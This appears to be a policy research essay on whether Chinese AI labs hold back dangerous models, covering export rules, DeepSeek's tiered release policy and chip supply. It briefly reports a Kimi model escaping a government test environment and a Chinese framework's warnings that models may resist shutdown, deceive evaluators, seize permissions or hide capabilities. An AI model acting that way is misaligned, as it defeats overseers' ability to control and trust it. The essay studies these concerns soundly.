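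The bans cover AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The licences would apply to the core technology of the most advanced large models, including weights, source code, design, and checkpoints saved during training. By ChinaTalk's reading, a model would need a licence if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, had more than two trillion parameters in total, or ranked in the world's top ten. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule, covering only models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked.

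The thresholds differ widely in which Chinese models they cover. As of 20 October, outside estimates put the largest released Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Four Chinese models exceeded the two-trillion-parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Mixture-of-experts designs explain how these models have so many parameters but fall below the compute threshold. The top-ten threshold could cover almost any prominent model, because the ministry named no ranking body and would accept rankings of usage, safety or training efficiency as well as performance.

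The ministry gave reasons that sound like safety concerns. Its spokesperson cited the danger that malicious groups would use AI against infrastructure and core government systems, and said the government wanted AI to remain under human control. But the draft also lists chip designs, computing clusters, advanced solar modules and technology for China's minority languages, which fit a different motive because none is dangerous in the way a tool for attacking power grids is. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as mainly intellectual property protection and those on cyber tools as mainly a matter of state security, but Xi Jinping linked intellectual property protection to national security in a 2020 speech.

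Although the draft is not yet law, companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. Registration also applies when a foreign company takes control of the technology. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The concern in that case was who would own the technology. Even the provision closest to AI safety limits only who receives a cyberattack tool, because a company under an export ban can still build one and sell it in China.

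Singer and Sheehan offer a broader explanation of the timing in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). They argue that Beijing loosens its control of AI when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government gave companies more room to catch up. The October draft fits this theory because it followed a summer in which Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. But a government worried about danger would also act then, because a model that catches up becomes both more valuable and more dangerous, so the timing doesn't show which motive was behind the draft.

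The draft rule does not forbid open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. A cautious legal department could instead advise against publishing, since the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. A company that withheld its weights in late 2026 could have been following that advice.

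### Weaker attack skills in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Within weeks of the draft, Chinese companies were releasing models that were less able to carry out cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut cyber functions from Hy4 before its release in November and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also report that the newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were better at defence.

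A chip shortage does not explain these cuts. Commercial gain is a poor explanation too, since a model that is worse at attacking software may also be less useful to the programmers and security testers who would pay for it. The remaining explanations are that the companies feared what the models would do, or that they expected the ministry to ban the export of anything that could attack critical infrastructure.

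There is some evidence of fear at Tencent. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, told an audience in Hong Kong in November that the cyber skills of models, and soon their biological skills, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". This is the kind of harm that the fourth condition requires, but he was speaking about the future and about models in general, and did not say why Tencent had changed Hy4.

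Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, broke out of a test environment run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Researchers said at the time that it lacked cybersecurity controls, although it did not try to break into other organisations. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in fourteen countries. Any of this could have led Moonshot to cut back K3.1 Pro without the ministry's involvement. Ding and Anderson quote no explanation from Moonshot.

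The method each company used could indicate when it made its decision. A developer can keep material on cyberattacks out of the pre-training data, which it must choose before a run that may last months, or suppress the skill in post-training, shortly before release. Tencent released Hy4 less than seven weeks after the ministry published its draft. If Tencent filtered the pre-training data, it probably decided to before the draft appeared, in which case the ministry's announcement cannot have been the cause, though private hints from officials could have been. If it acted in post-training, it could easily have been responding to the draft. Bloomberg's report does not specify which method either company used.

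Removing offensive material from training protects better than training a model to refuse, because users can strip refusals from an open model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called removal a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not a complete solution.

A company concerned only with the export rules would not need to weaken the version it sells inside China, whereas one that feared misuse should weaken every version, since Chinese hackers can do harm too. Ding and Anderson describe the cuts without mentioning separate domestic versions, which is slight evidence that the companies feared misuse. But maintaining two versions is expensive, so a company concerned only with the export rules might weaken both. These two cases meet the first three conditions, unless officials privately ordered the cuts, but it is unclear whether they meet the fourth.

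### Alibaba's closed flagship

By November 2026 Alibaba had released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This was a larger change than the cuts at Tencent and Moonshot, because Alibaba's open models are among the most downloaded in the world.

Alibaba had also reduced the cyberattack skills of its recent models, so it had less need than other companies to withhold the weights for that reason. Withholding them could still add protection, because outsiders with the weights could train the missing skills back in. But a company that kept its model closed would lose some of the benefit of having made it safer, unless it wanted the model closed for other reasons.

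Alibaba has a clear commercial reason to withhold its flagship, since customers who cannot download the model must pay to use it in Alibaba's cloud. The company continued to publish smaller models. TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, three billion of them active. This pattern fits a company that gives away a small model to attract developers and charges for the large one, but it also fits one that is worried only about its strongest model.

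The draft export rules may have given Alibaba another reason to withhold the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but commerce is the better explanation, because the company had already kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 closed in the spring, half a year before the draft. Qwen3.8-Max has more than two trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion, so its future flagships would all need licences under the draft. Publishing the weights could have meant registering an export under untested rules. Bloomberg reports no statement from Alibaba that danger was the reason, and without one the case does not count as safety-motivated restraint.

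### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed statement from any of these companies about when it would withhold a model. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported the same day that the company had posted a summary in the transparency section of its website. The policy covers "systemic risk", the large-scale harm that the most advanced general-purpose models might cause, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

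For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier, and uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model online and publish its weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures and explicit approval; before publishing weights, also tests without guardrails and consideration of a staged release |
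| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis; no publication of weights without documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety |

A red line is a limit that the developer treats as unacceptable to cross. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had already used the term in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) for intolerable thresholds, alongside "yellow lines" that give early warning. The margin of safety is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after protective measures. Inc. Russia (2026), the Russian edition of the business magazine, reports that DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular capabilities if it cannot show a sufficient margin. It also reports that an internal ethics committee approves L2 releases.

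DeepSeek rates the areas separately because a model can trail the leaders in general and still be unusually good at one dangerous task. It also judges the weights and the online service separately. The company can block requests and update its protections on its own servers, but a downloaded copy doesn't include those protections. DeepSeek therefore tests candidates for open release with the protections switched off, which is much closer to what an attacker would have. A model could pass for the online service and fail for download. In a passage quoted by Exame, DeepSeek says the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it.

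#### Release but not training

DeepSeek describes the policy as a way to identify, measure and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, which would include training, but the reported rules all apply after a model has been trained. None of the published accounts describes a size or a test result during training at which DeepSeek would stop a run. DeepSeek could limit a capability if the margin is too small, but it would decide this after training, when it considers publishing the weights. The document is a summary, and the full policy may contain more.

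The policy sets no value for S, the largest training run that a developer thinks safe, so a developer could follow it and still train the largest model its chips allow. The policy is evidence only of conditional restraint on release, since DeepSeek has not announced that it is closing any particular model.

#### A threshold that moves

All three tiers depend on other developers' models, so the same capability can fall into different tiers at different times. Suppose models are scored on how well they can carry out cyberattacks, and a model that scores 80 can help an amateur shut down a hospital. The global frontier is at 60 and rises by 20 points a year, and a chip shortage keeps DeepSeek a year behind, at 40. In two years DeepSeek reaches 80, when the frontier is at 100. DeepSeek's model is now dangerous, but it has never come near L3, and the strict rule on weights has never applied to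 it.

The model would fall into L2 if it were the strongest open model of its day. DeepSeek would then have to analyse it against its red lines, test it without guardrails and approve its release, and an honest analysis might well block the release. But if a competitor had already published a model that scored 85, DeepSeek's would fall into L1, and DeepSeek could release it without a red-line analysis. If every Chinese company adopted the same policy, only the one publishing the strongest open model would face a hard decision, and the others could release theirs afterwards.

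Comparing models in this way is sensible because when attackers can already download a strong model, a weaker one gives them little that is new. The idea is not unique to DeepSeek. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models" in its template for such policies. The argument is good for L1, where the stronger model is public. It is much weaker for the line between L2 and L3, because most of the best models are closed. Anthropic letting vetted organisations use a dangerous capability on its own servers does not make it safe for DeepSeek to give the same capability to everyone a year later.

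DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company is one to two years behind the Americans. If so, a general lack of chips keeps most of its models out of L3, where its strict rule applies. Its continued publication of weights would then not show whether it would obey the rule when doing so became expensive.

A chip shortage does not completely rule out L3, because a company can catch up in a single field. If Mythos 5 is taken as the frontier, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 under DeepSeek's rules on CyberGym, where Z.ai reported a slightly higher score than Mythos 5's. On ExploitBench, it would have been below the frontier, since Mythos 5 scored more than twenty points higher. Z.ai reached those scores through extra post-training on an existing base model, which a company can do without enough chips for a larger pre-training run. The tier therefore depends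 on which test DeepSeek chooses and whether it counts models the public cannot use as part of the frontier. The reported wording specifies neither.

DeepSeek also keeps considerable discretion over the red lines. It says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). The company documents the margin of safety internally, and the reports mention no outside reviewer. A committee that wanted to publish a model could judge the margin sufficient without anyone outside seeing the calculation.

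#### Why DeepSeek adopted it

DeepSeek gives harm as its reason and names the specific harms. Its open models had made it popular with businesses that want to run a model on their own machines, and Inc. Russia notes that these customers could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot if DeepSeek closed its own. If DeepSeek had no concern about danger, it had little reason to write down conditions for giving up this advantage.

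Still, DeepSeek would gain from closing the models that the strict rule covers. Customers would pay most for a world-leading model, and without the weights they would depend on DeepSeek's own service. The policy lets DeepSeek release models that trail the frontier, which attracts users with little loss of revenue, and gives the company a respectable reason to charge for a model that leads. In September DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion fundraising round, and its new investors will presumably want revenue.

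The draft export rules support the same conclusion. A model at the global frontier in a dangerous field would almost certainly be in the top ten on some ranking, so its weights might need an export licence anyway. If so, DeepSeek would give up little by promising not to publish them without good evidence.

Similarities with two other documents suggest that DeepSeek wrote its policy partly with European requirements in mind, though no source confirms this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the term "systemic risk" and covers the same four areas, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. METR's template, which resembles both companies' policies, draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Few companies outside the West had published anything comparable before. Of the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier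 AI Safety Policies*, one is South Korean, one is from the United Arab Emirates and none is Chinese.

The motives are not mutually exclusive, and the policy alone does not show which mattered most. The first L3 model will be more informative, particularly if DeepSeek withholds paid access as well as the weights. Withholding only the weights would be consistent with both commercial motives and caution, but refusing to sell access would mean giving up revenue.

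### How rarely developers publish safety tests

The strongest evidence against Chinese caution comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm. It reviewed 857 models that the nine main Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. Nine models, or 1.1 per cent, had one by launch day.

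SemiAnalysis accepted many kinds of result, including tests of harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It did not count general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. That leaves thirteen for which developers apparently disclosed something, but no result for a specific model.

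The count covers only published test results, and SemiAnalysis warned that companies could have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so 3.6 per cent cannot show that Chinese companies are less open than others. The total goes back to 2021 and includes many models that were too weak to need testing for weapons knowledge. Transformer thought that even DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

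Another of the firm's findings avoids most of these problems. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control. This finding concerns only frontier models, so small or old ones do not dilute it. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 cover only cyberattack.

Developers may have tested even those models privately, and DeepSeek's new policy would not necessarily change the count, because the company could test every model as the policy requires, record the margin of safety internally and publish nothing. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese developers feel little pressure to prove their caution to outsiders, but weaker evidence that they lack caution. They also exclude any model that a developer decided not to release, because SemiAnalysis counted only releases.

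### Sixteen models in September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Around that time, Chinese developers released sixteen models in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to NDTV Profit's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. An engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected Amodei's idea and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

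The number of releases is a poor measure of danger. Sixteen small models may together pose less risk than one large one, and a developer behind the frontier can release often without reaching a capability that the leaders have not already tested. Companies also usually set release dates well in advance, so most of the sixteen would probably have appeared regardless of what Amodei wrote.

The engineer's remark is more useful because he gave a reason. He objected to the people asking for a slowdown and to what they might gain from it. Other Chinese observers also questioned the motives behind such calls. The suspicion is understandable, since a slowdown would help preserve the American lead, and open Chinese models are cheap rivals to closed American ones. Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek and other companies of training on Claude's answers through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The remark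 is evidence against support for a coordinated slowdown, but it is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek would hold back a dangerous model. One engineer does not speak for the company, and a developer that distrusts Anthropic can still fear what its own next model might do.

### What the Governance Framework asks

The AI Safety Governance Framework, the government's main document on the dangers of advanced AI, does not require companies to hold anything back. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published version 3.0 in September 2026. Actualno reports that it was the first version to warn that the most powerful models may bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. According to the Indian Express, the new text also warns that models might obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, and conceal what they can do.

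AI safety specialists elsewhere worry about these risks too, and their inclusion in an official Chinese document gives developers a reason to look for them. But SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They do not require frontier developers to assess a model's dangers when it becomes more capable, or to publish their findings.

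The framework did not compel DeepSeek to adopt its December policy. If it had, the policy would be evidence about the state rather than the company. DeepSeek had more freedom to choose, although the draft export rules and informal pressure from officials may have narrowed that freedom. Binding rules could come soon. In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and one of its officials said the country intended to build security measures into the development process. If those standards become compulsory, outsiders will find it harder to credit a company with caution when it withholds a model, because the company may only be obeying the law.

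## What do developers do when the supply of chips changes?

Chinese release rules don't limit training, so they can't show why a training run is small. A change in the supply of chips can, if it works as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes one suspected cause and leaves the others roughly unchanged. When a government lets developers get more chips, C (the largest run that a developer's chips allow) rises, but a model of any given capability is as dangerous as before. The developer's response depends on which limit was keeping its runs small.

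### What each explanation predicts

| Why the run was small | If the developer gains chips | If the developer loses chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Runs grow after a delay, until another limit binds | Runs shrink or take longer |
| Efficiency | The run stays about the same size, and the chips go to customers, experiments or rental | Little changes until the chips no longer cover the preferred run |
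| Caution | Runs stop growing once models reach a capability that the developer thinks too dangerous, even with chips to spare | Little changes until the chips no longer cover the permitted run |

New chips can take many months to affect the models a developer releases. If chips arrive in January, and engineers take three months to install them, three to train a model and three for post-training and tests, the first model trained on them comes out in October. An observer who checks the developer's releases in July will find no effect.

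Efficiency and caution are hard to tell apart because either one leaves a developer with spare chips, which it will put to other uses. But a developer that holds back for efficiency will still accept capability improvements that take few resources, such as a better method or more post-training. One that holds back out of caution will turn down even an improvement that takes almost no resources if it would take the model past the capability level the developer fears.

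### A worked comparison

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Their government then holds a lottery for imported chips. A wins and triples its supply, while B gets no new chips. A year later, A trains a model with 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.8 times as much as before. B trains one with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.2 times as much as before, because its engineers have learned to run the old machines more reliably.

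A would probably have made similar improvements without the new chips, so B's growth is an estimate of how much A's run would have grown anyway. Dividing A's growth of 2.8 times by B's 1.2 gives an estimated growth of about 2.3 times due to the new chips. If A had used its new chips exactly as it used the old ones, its run would have grown 3.6 times (3 × 1.2), to 7.2 × 10^25. On a logarithmic scale, the growth due to the new chips was about 77 per cent of the growth in A's chip supply (ln 2.33 / ln 3 = 0.77).

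This is good evidence that a shortage of chips set the size of A's earlier run. It also shows that S, the largest run A thinks safe, is at least 5.6 × 10^25. But it does not show why A stopped short of 7.2 × 10^25. A may have set aside some of the chips for customers, or its board may have decided that 5.6 × 10^25 was the most it would risk. Another shipment would help settle this, because A would probably enlarge its run again if it were dividing its chips between training and customers, but would not if it had reached its safety limit.

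If A had got the chips by lobbying for them because it was planning a bigger model, instead of by lottery, and B had not bothered to lobby, part of the difference between them would reflect A's greater ambition. Real governments do not allocate chips by lottery, so comparisons between real developers can have this problem.

### Why a flat result is ambiguous

Suppose instead that A triples its chips and its training run grows by a factor of only 1.2, the same as B's. Caution would produce this result, but so would several ordinary causes. The new chips may have arrived too recently to be used in the run. They may be a different make from A's existing chips, so A cannot combine the two in a single run. A may be using them to serve customers it used to turn away. It may lack the annotated data that would make a bigger model worth training, or it may have found a way to reach the same capability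 with less compute.

Measurement error could also hide a real effect. Estimates of the run behind Kimi K3 vary from about 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how much text Moonshot is assumed to have used. An error of that size in A's figures would hide nearly all of a 2.3-fold response.

To interpret a flat result, an observer therefore has to know where the new chips went and whether A's models kept improving. Company accounts and cloud prices may give some idea of where the chips went, and test scores some idea of whether the models improved. If capability also levelled off, and A had declined ways of raising it that needed little compute, caution would become a serious possible explanation.

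### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The American controls of October 2022 are an imperfect test of how Chinese developers respond to a reduced supply of chips. The developers did not choose the controls, but Nvidia softened their effect on supply by making a compliant chip for the Chinese market, the H800. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek used the H800 for its V3 and R1 models.

An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries of advanced chips meant "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre abroad that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but apparently they could rent them. Demand moved to neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared in lists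 of the ten largest importers of AI chips. The controls moved some of Chinese developers' computing abroad instead of eliminating it.

Epoch AI's data on run sizes don't show how much the export controls mattered, because Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to Chinese models from October 2021 to January 2025. That period includes the year before the first controls and the 27 months after them, so any slowdown in 2023 would be averaged into the overall rate. Chinese runs did keep growing while the controls were in force. When Epoch AI counted only the largest model at each date, run size grew 3.1-fold a year for Chinese models and 4.2-fold a year for others.

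The closest published work to the comparison of A and B is a study by Jin and colleagues, which counted how often developers "forked" language-model projects on GitHub, meaning they copied the code to work on themselves. In the periods around major US policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese-associated projects and 0.012 for US-associated ones. The gap was widest around export controls that directly restricted access to compute. This suggests that Chinese developers turned to open models when access to chips looked uncertain. The size of anyone's training run can't be inferred from these forks, because copying a project takes almost no compute.

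### Three months without the H20

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its H20 stock before the government reversed course in July.

The three months between the H20 licence requirement and its reversal were too short to show how developers respond to a change in chip supply. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July, the month of the reversal, but most of its training must have happened earlier, on chips Moonshot already had. The H20 was also a slowed-down chip, better suited to running models than training them, so losing it would have hurt a developer's service to customers first. DeepSeek's R2 missed its expected release in early May, just after the licence requirement began, but press accounts attributed the delay to failed attempts to train it on Huawei chips and to slow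 data labelling.

The American reversal let Nvidia sell the H20 again, but it did little to restore the supply because Beijing pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip, as James (2026) recalls in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, a far stronger chip.

| Date | What happened |
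|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | A US rule replaces the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review; ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have approval to buy more than 400,000 |
| July 2026 | A US official tells Congress that very few have shipped |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent have received about 10,000 each |
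| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 are in storage in Hong Kong |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping them to China |

Washington attached conditions to H200 sales to China, including third-party testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But most of the delay came from the Chinese side. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, said a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says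 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on how many chips it delivered later. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on the unofficial market, or about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. The true number could be higher, because a server's price includes other parts and the dealer's margin, but it is still a small fraction of what the three companies had approval to buy.

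Even 10,000 H200s would matter to a single developer. They are about as fast at arithmetic as the ten thousand chips of the invented company Redleaf, so they could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. By outside estimates, that is 50% more than the largest training run for any released Chinese model. If chip shortage was the binding constraint, a company that received them in August 2026 and used them all for one run could release a larger model in the first half of 2027. Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026, too soon for the delivery to have contributed much, and nobody has published the model's training compute.

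DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April 2026, and K3, a much larger run than K2, followed in July. Both came after the American clearance of the H200, but the clearance cannot explain either, because almost no H200s had arrived. ByteDance and Tencent had permission for hundreds of thousands of chips in January and had not trained a much larger model by summer, but the chips were in Hong Kong. Anyone who dated the experiment from President Trump's announcement could mistake this for restraint by companies with chips to spare.

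### A scarcity made in Beijing

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in ninety days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, enough for roughly 85 training runs the size of K3's. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on people familiar with the matter, attributes China's refusal to approve imports to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

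Beijing directed buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, but the city's data centres could hardly have powered them. Tom's Hardware calculates that an eight-chip server draws about ten kilowatts, so 500,000 chips need roughly 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts. The new cluster meant to relieve this capacity shortage will not open until 2029.

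The Chinese state, unlike the companies, is choosing this scarcity, but the pattern of approvals is evidence against reading that choice as national restraint. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips first for inference, according to a report by The Information that Reuters repeated. A government that feared more powerful models would restrict chips for training before chips for inference, but Beijing did the opposite. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while the country remained focused on self-sufficiency.

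The policy also makes comparisons between developers unreliable. The commission decides which companies get chips, and it may prefer those with the most ambitious plans. If the recipients then train larger models than the others, both the chips and the plans will have contributed to the difference.

Beijing's guidance could reduce run sizes for years without any change in Chinese developers' views on danger. It could also increase run sizes later. If companies' orders help Huawei improve its chips, the limit on C that Beijing accepts now would lead to a higher C afterwards, whereas a safety limit would not change with the supply of chips.

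### Computing abroad and smuggled chips

The controls and Beijing's guidance both apply mainly to chips that enter the mainland, so a developer's C may be much larger than the official deliveries suggest. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the American rule of November 2026, which restricts sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). By comparison, licensed sales to China at the autumn's rate would come to less than $10 billion a year. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because the rule also covers shipments to five countries for non-Chinese customers, and Nvidia said it expected no effect on its total revenue.

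The Wall Street Journal reported on 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. The United States does not allow these chips into China. If all of them were available for one task and as fast as Nvidia's B200, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. By outside estimates, that is more than ten times the compute used to train any released Chinese model. Ten thousand H200s would add only about 12 per cent to that capacity, so ByteDance's August delivery may be a poor test of how developers respond to more chips.

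Deliberate caution could explain the gap between 2.5 × 10^26 and any known Chinese training run. A company could also have this gap because it uses the Malaysian chips to serve its users, because many of the chips are not yet running, or because it has trained a large model that outsiders have not measured. Nobody can distinguish these explanations without knowing how the chips are used.

Models contain some evidence of what chips their developers had. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers that depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of those numbers survive training. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026 by Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, searched for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. Six models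 released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H200.

The group tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The group also reproduced the patterns of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips. The method identifies the machine that created a model's starting numbers. A different machine could have done the training, though that would be odd. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the method does not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke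 the law.

Moonshot is the closest public match to developer A. It trained K2 before its change of chips and K3 after, and the K3 run was three to eight times as large. The shortage explanation predicts this kind of growth. But Moonshot presumably sought out Blackwell chips because it wanted a bigger model, so no outside event changed its supply, and there is no developer B. The sequence shows that Moonshot was willing to train at K3's size once it could, but not how much of the growth the new chips caused.

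Smuggling adds more chips, though nobody can measure well how many. CNA reports that small quantities of H200s have reached China through intermediaries, according to three people. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips sold for more than 20 million yuan. The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that US authorities are investigating whether a woman who had a relationship with Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to smuggle chips to China.

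The prices are more useful than the smuggling cases. Someone who pays three times the earlier price for a server expects to earn more than that from it, so at least some Chinese buyers would use many more chips if they could get them at the normal price. The prices do not show whether these buyers wanted the chips for training.

### The rule of November 2026

The supply change most likely to produce a usable result is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule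 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Seven hundred and fifty H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, less than Kimi K2's training run used. A run the size of K3's would take well over two years. The threshold counts linked data centres together but not separate ones, so a developer might still rent 750 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would be useful for experiments and for serving customers, but not for one large run, because the chips in a run must exchange results at every step. If the US government refuses most licences, the rule will reduce the size of the largest runs that Chinese companies can do abroad but leave much of their other work unaffected.

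The rule also affects some developers more than others. Tencent and Alibaba have used computing abroad, according to UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model*, and ByteDance appears to depend on it heavily. A developer that trains mainly on machines in China would lose little. If chip shortage has been limiting the size of training runs, the companies that rented abroad should train smaller models, or take longer over them, than those that did not. If developers had instead been keeping their runs well below what their chips allowed, for efficiency or out of caution, the two groups should look much the same.

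On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule would probably slow the development of the company's next model. His colleague James Mitchell said it would have little effect on cloud revenue, because that business mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent had some reason to blame Washington for a late model, but Lau's admission deserves some weight because investors would rather hear that nothing will be late. It suggests that the supply of computing abroad was limiting how fast Tencent could train its models.

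Other changes will make the result harder to interpret. China's Commerce Ministry published draft export rules a month before the American rule, and DeepSeek's policy on dangerous models appeared two weeks after it, so a smaller model in 2027 could reflect new attitudes to danger as well as lost chips. Companies may also hurry to finish large runs before 17 February, which would make the following months look quieter. The ministry has also promised countermeasures without saying what they will be.

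### What an order for chips reveals

Chinese developers have been trying hard to get more computing power. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the controls, at a total list price above $35 billion, according to an October Reuters report that CNA repeats. Tencent's capital spending was 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and 81.4 billion in the third quarter, so in nine months it spent about twice as much as in all of 2025. UA.News gives 65.1 billion for the third quarter, possibly because the two figures treat advance payments differently. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) describes these payments as abnormally high. Alibaba's three-year plan of over $53 billion and DeepSeek's two fundraising rounds also suggest that developers want more computing power.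 According to James's account of the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sought 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000.

A developer that seeks more chips may still be holding back in some ways. But if it wants the chips to train a larger model than its last one, then fear of a larger model did not set the size of the last one. Liang told investors that he wanted chips for that purpose, so if the transcript is accurate, caution was not limiting the size of DeepSeek's training runs in May 2026.

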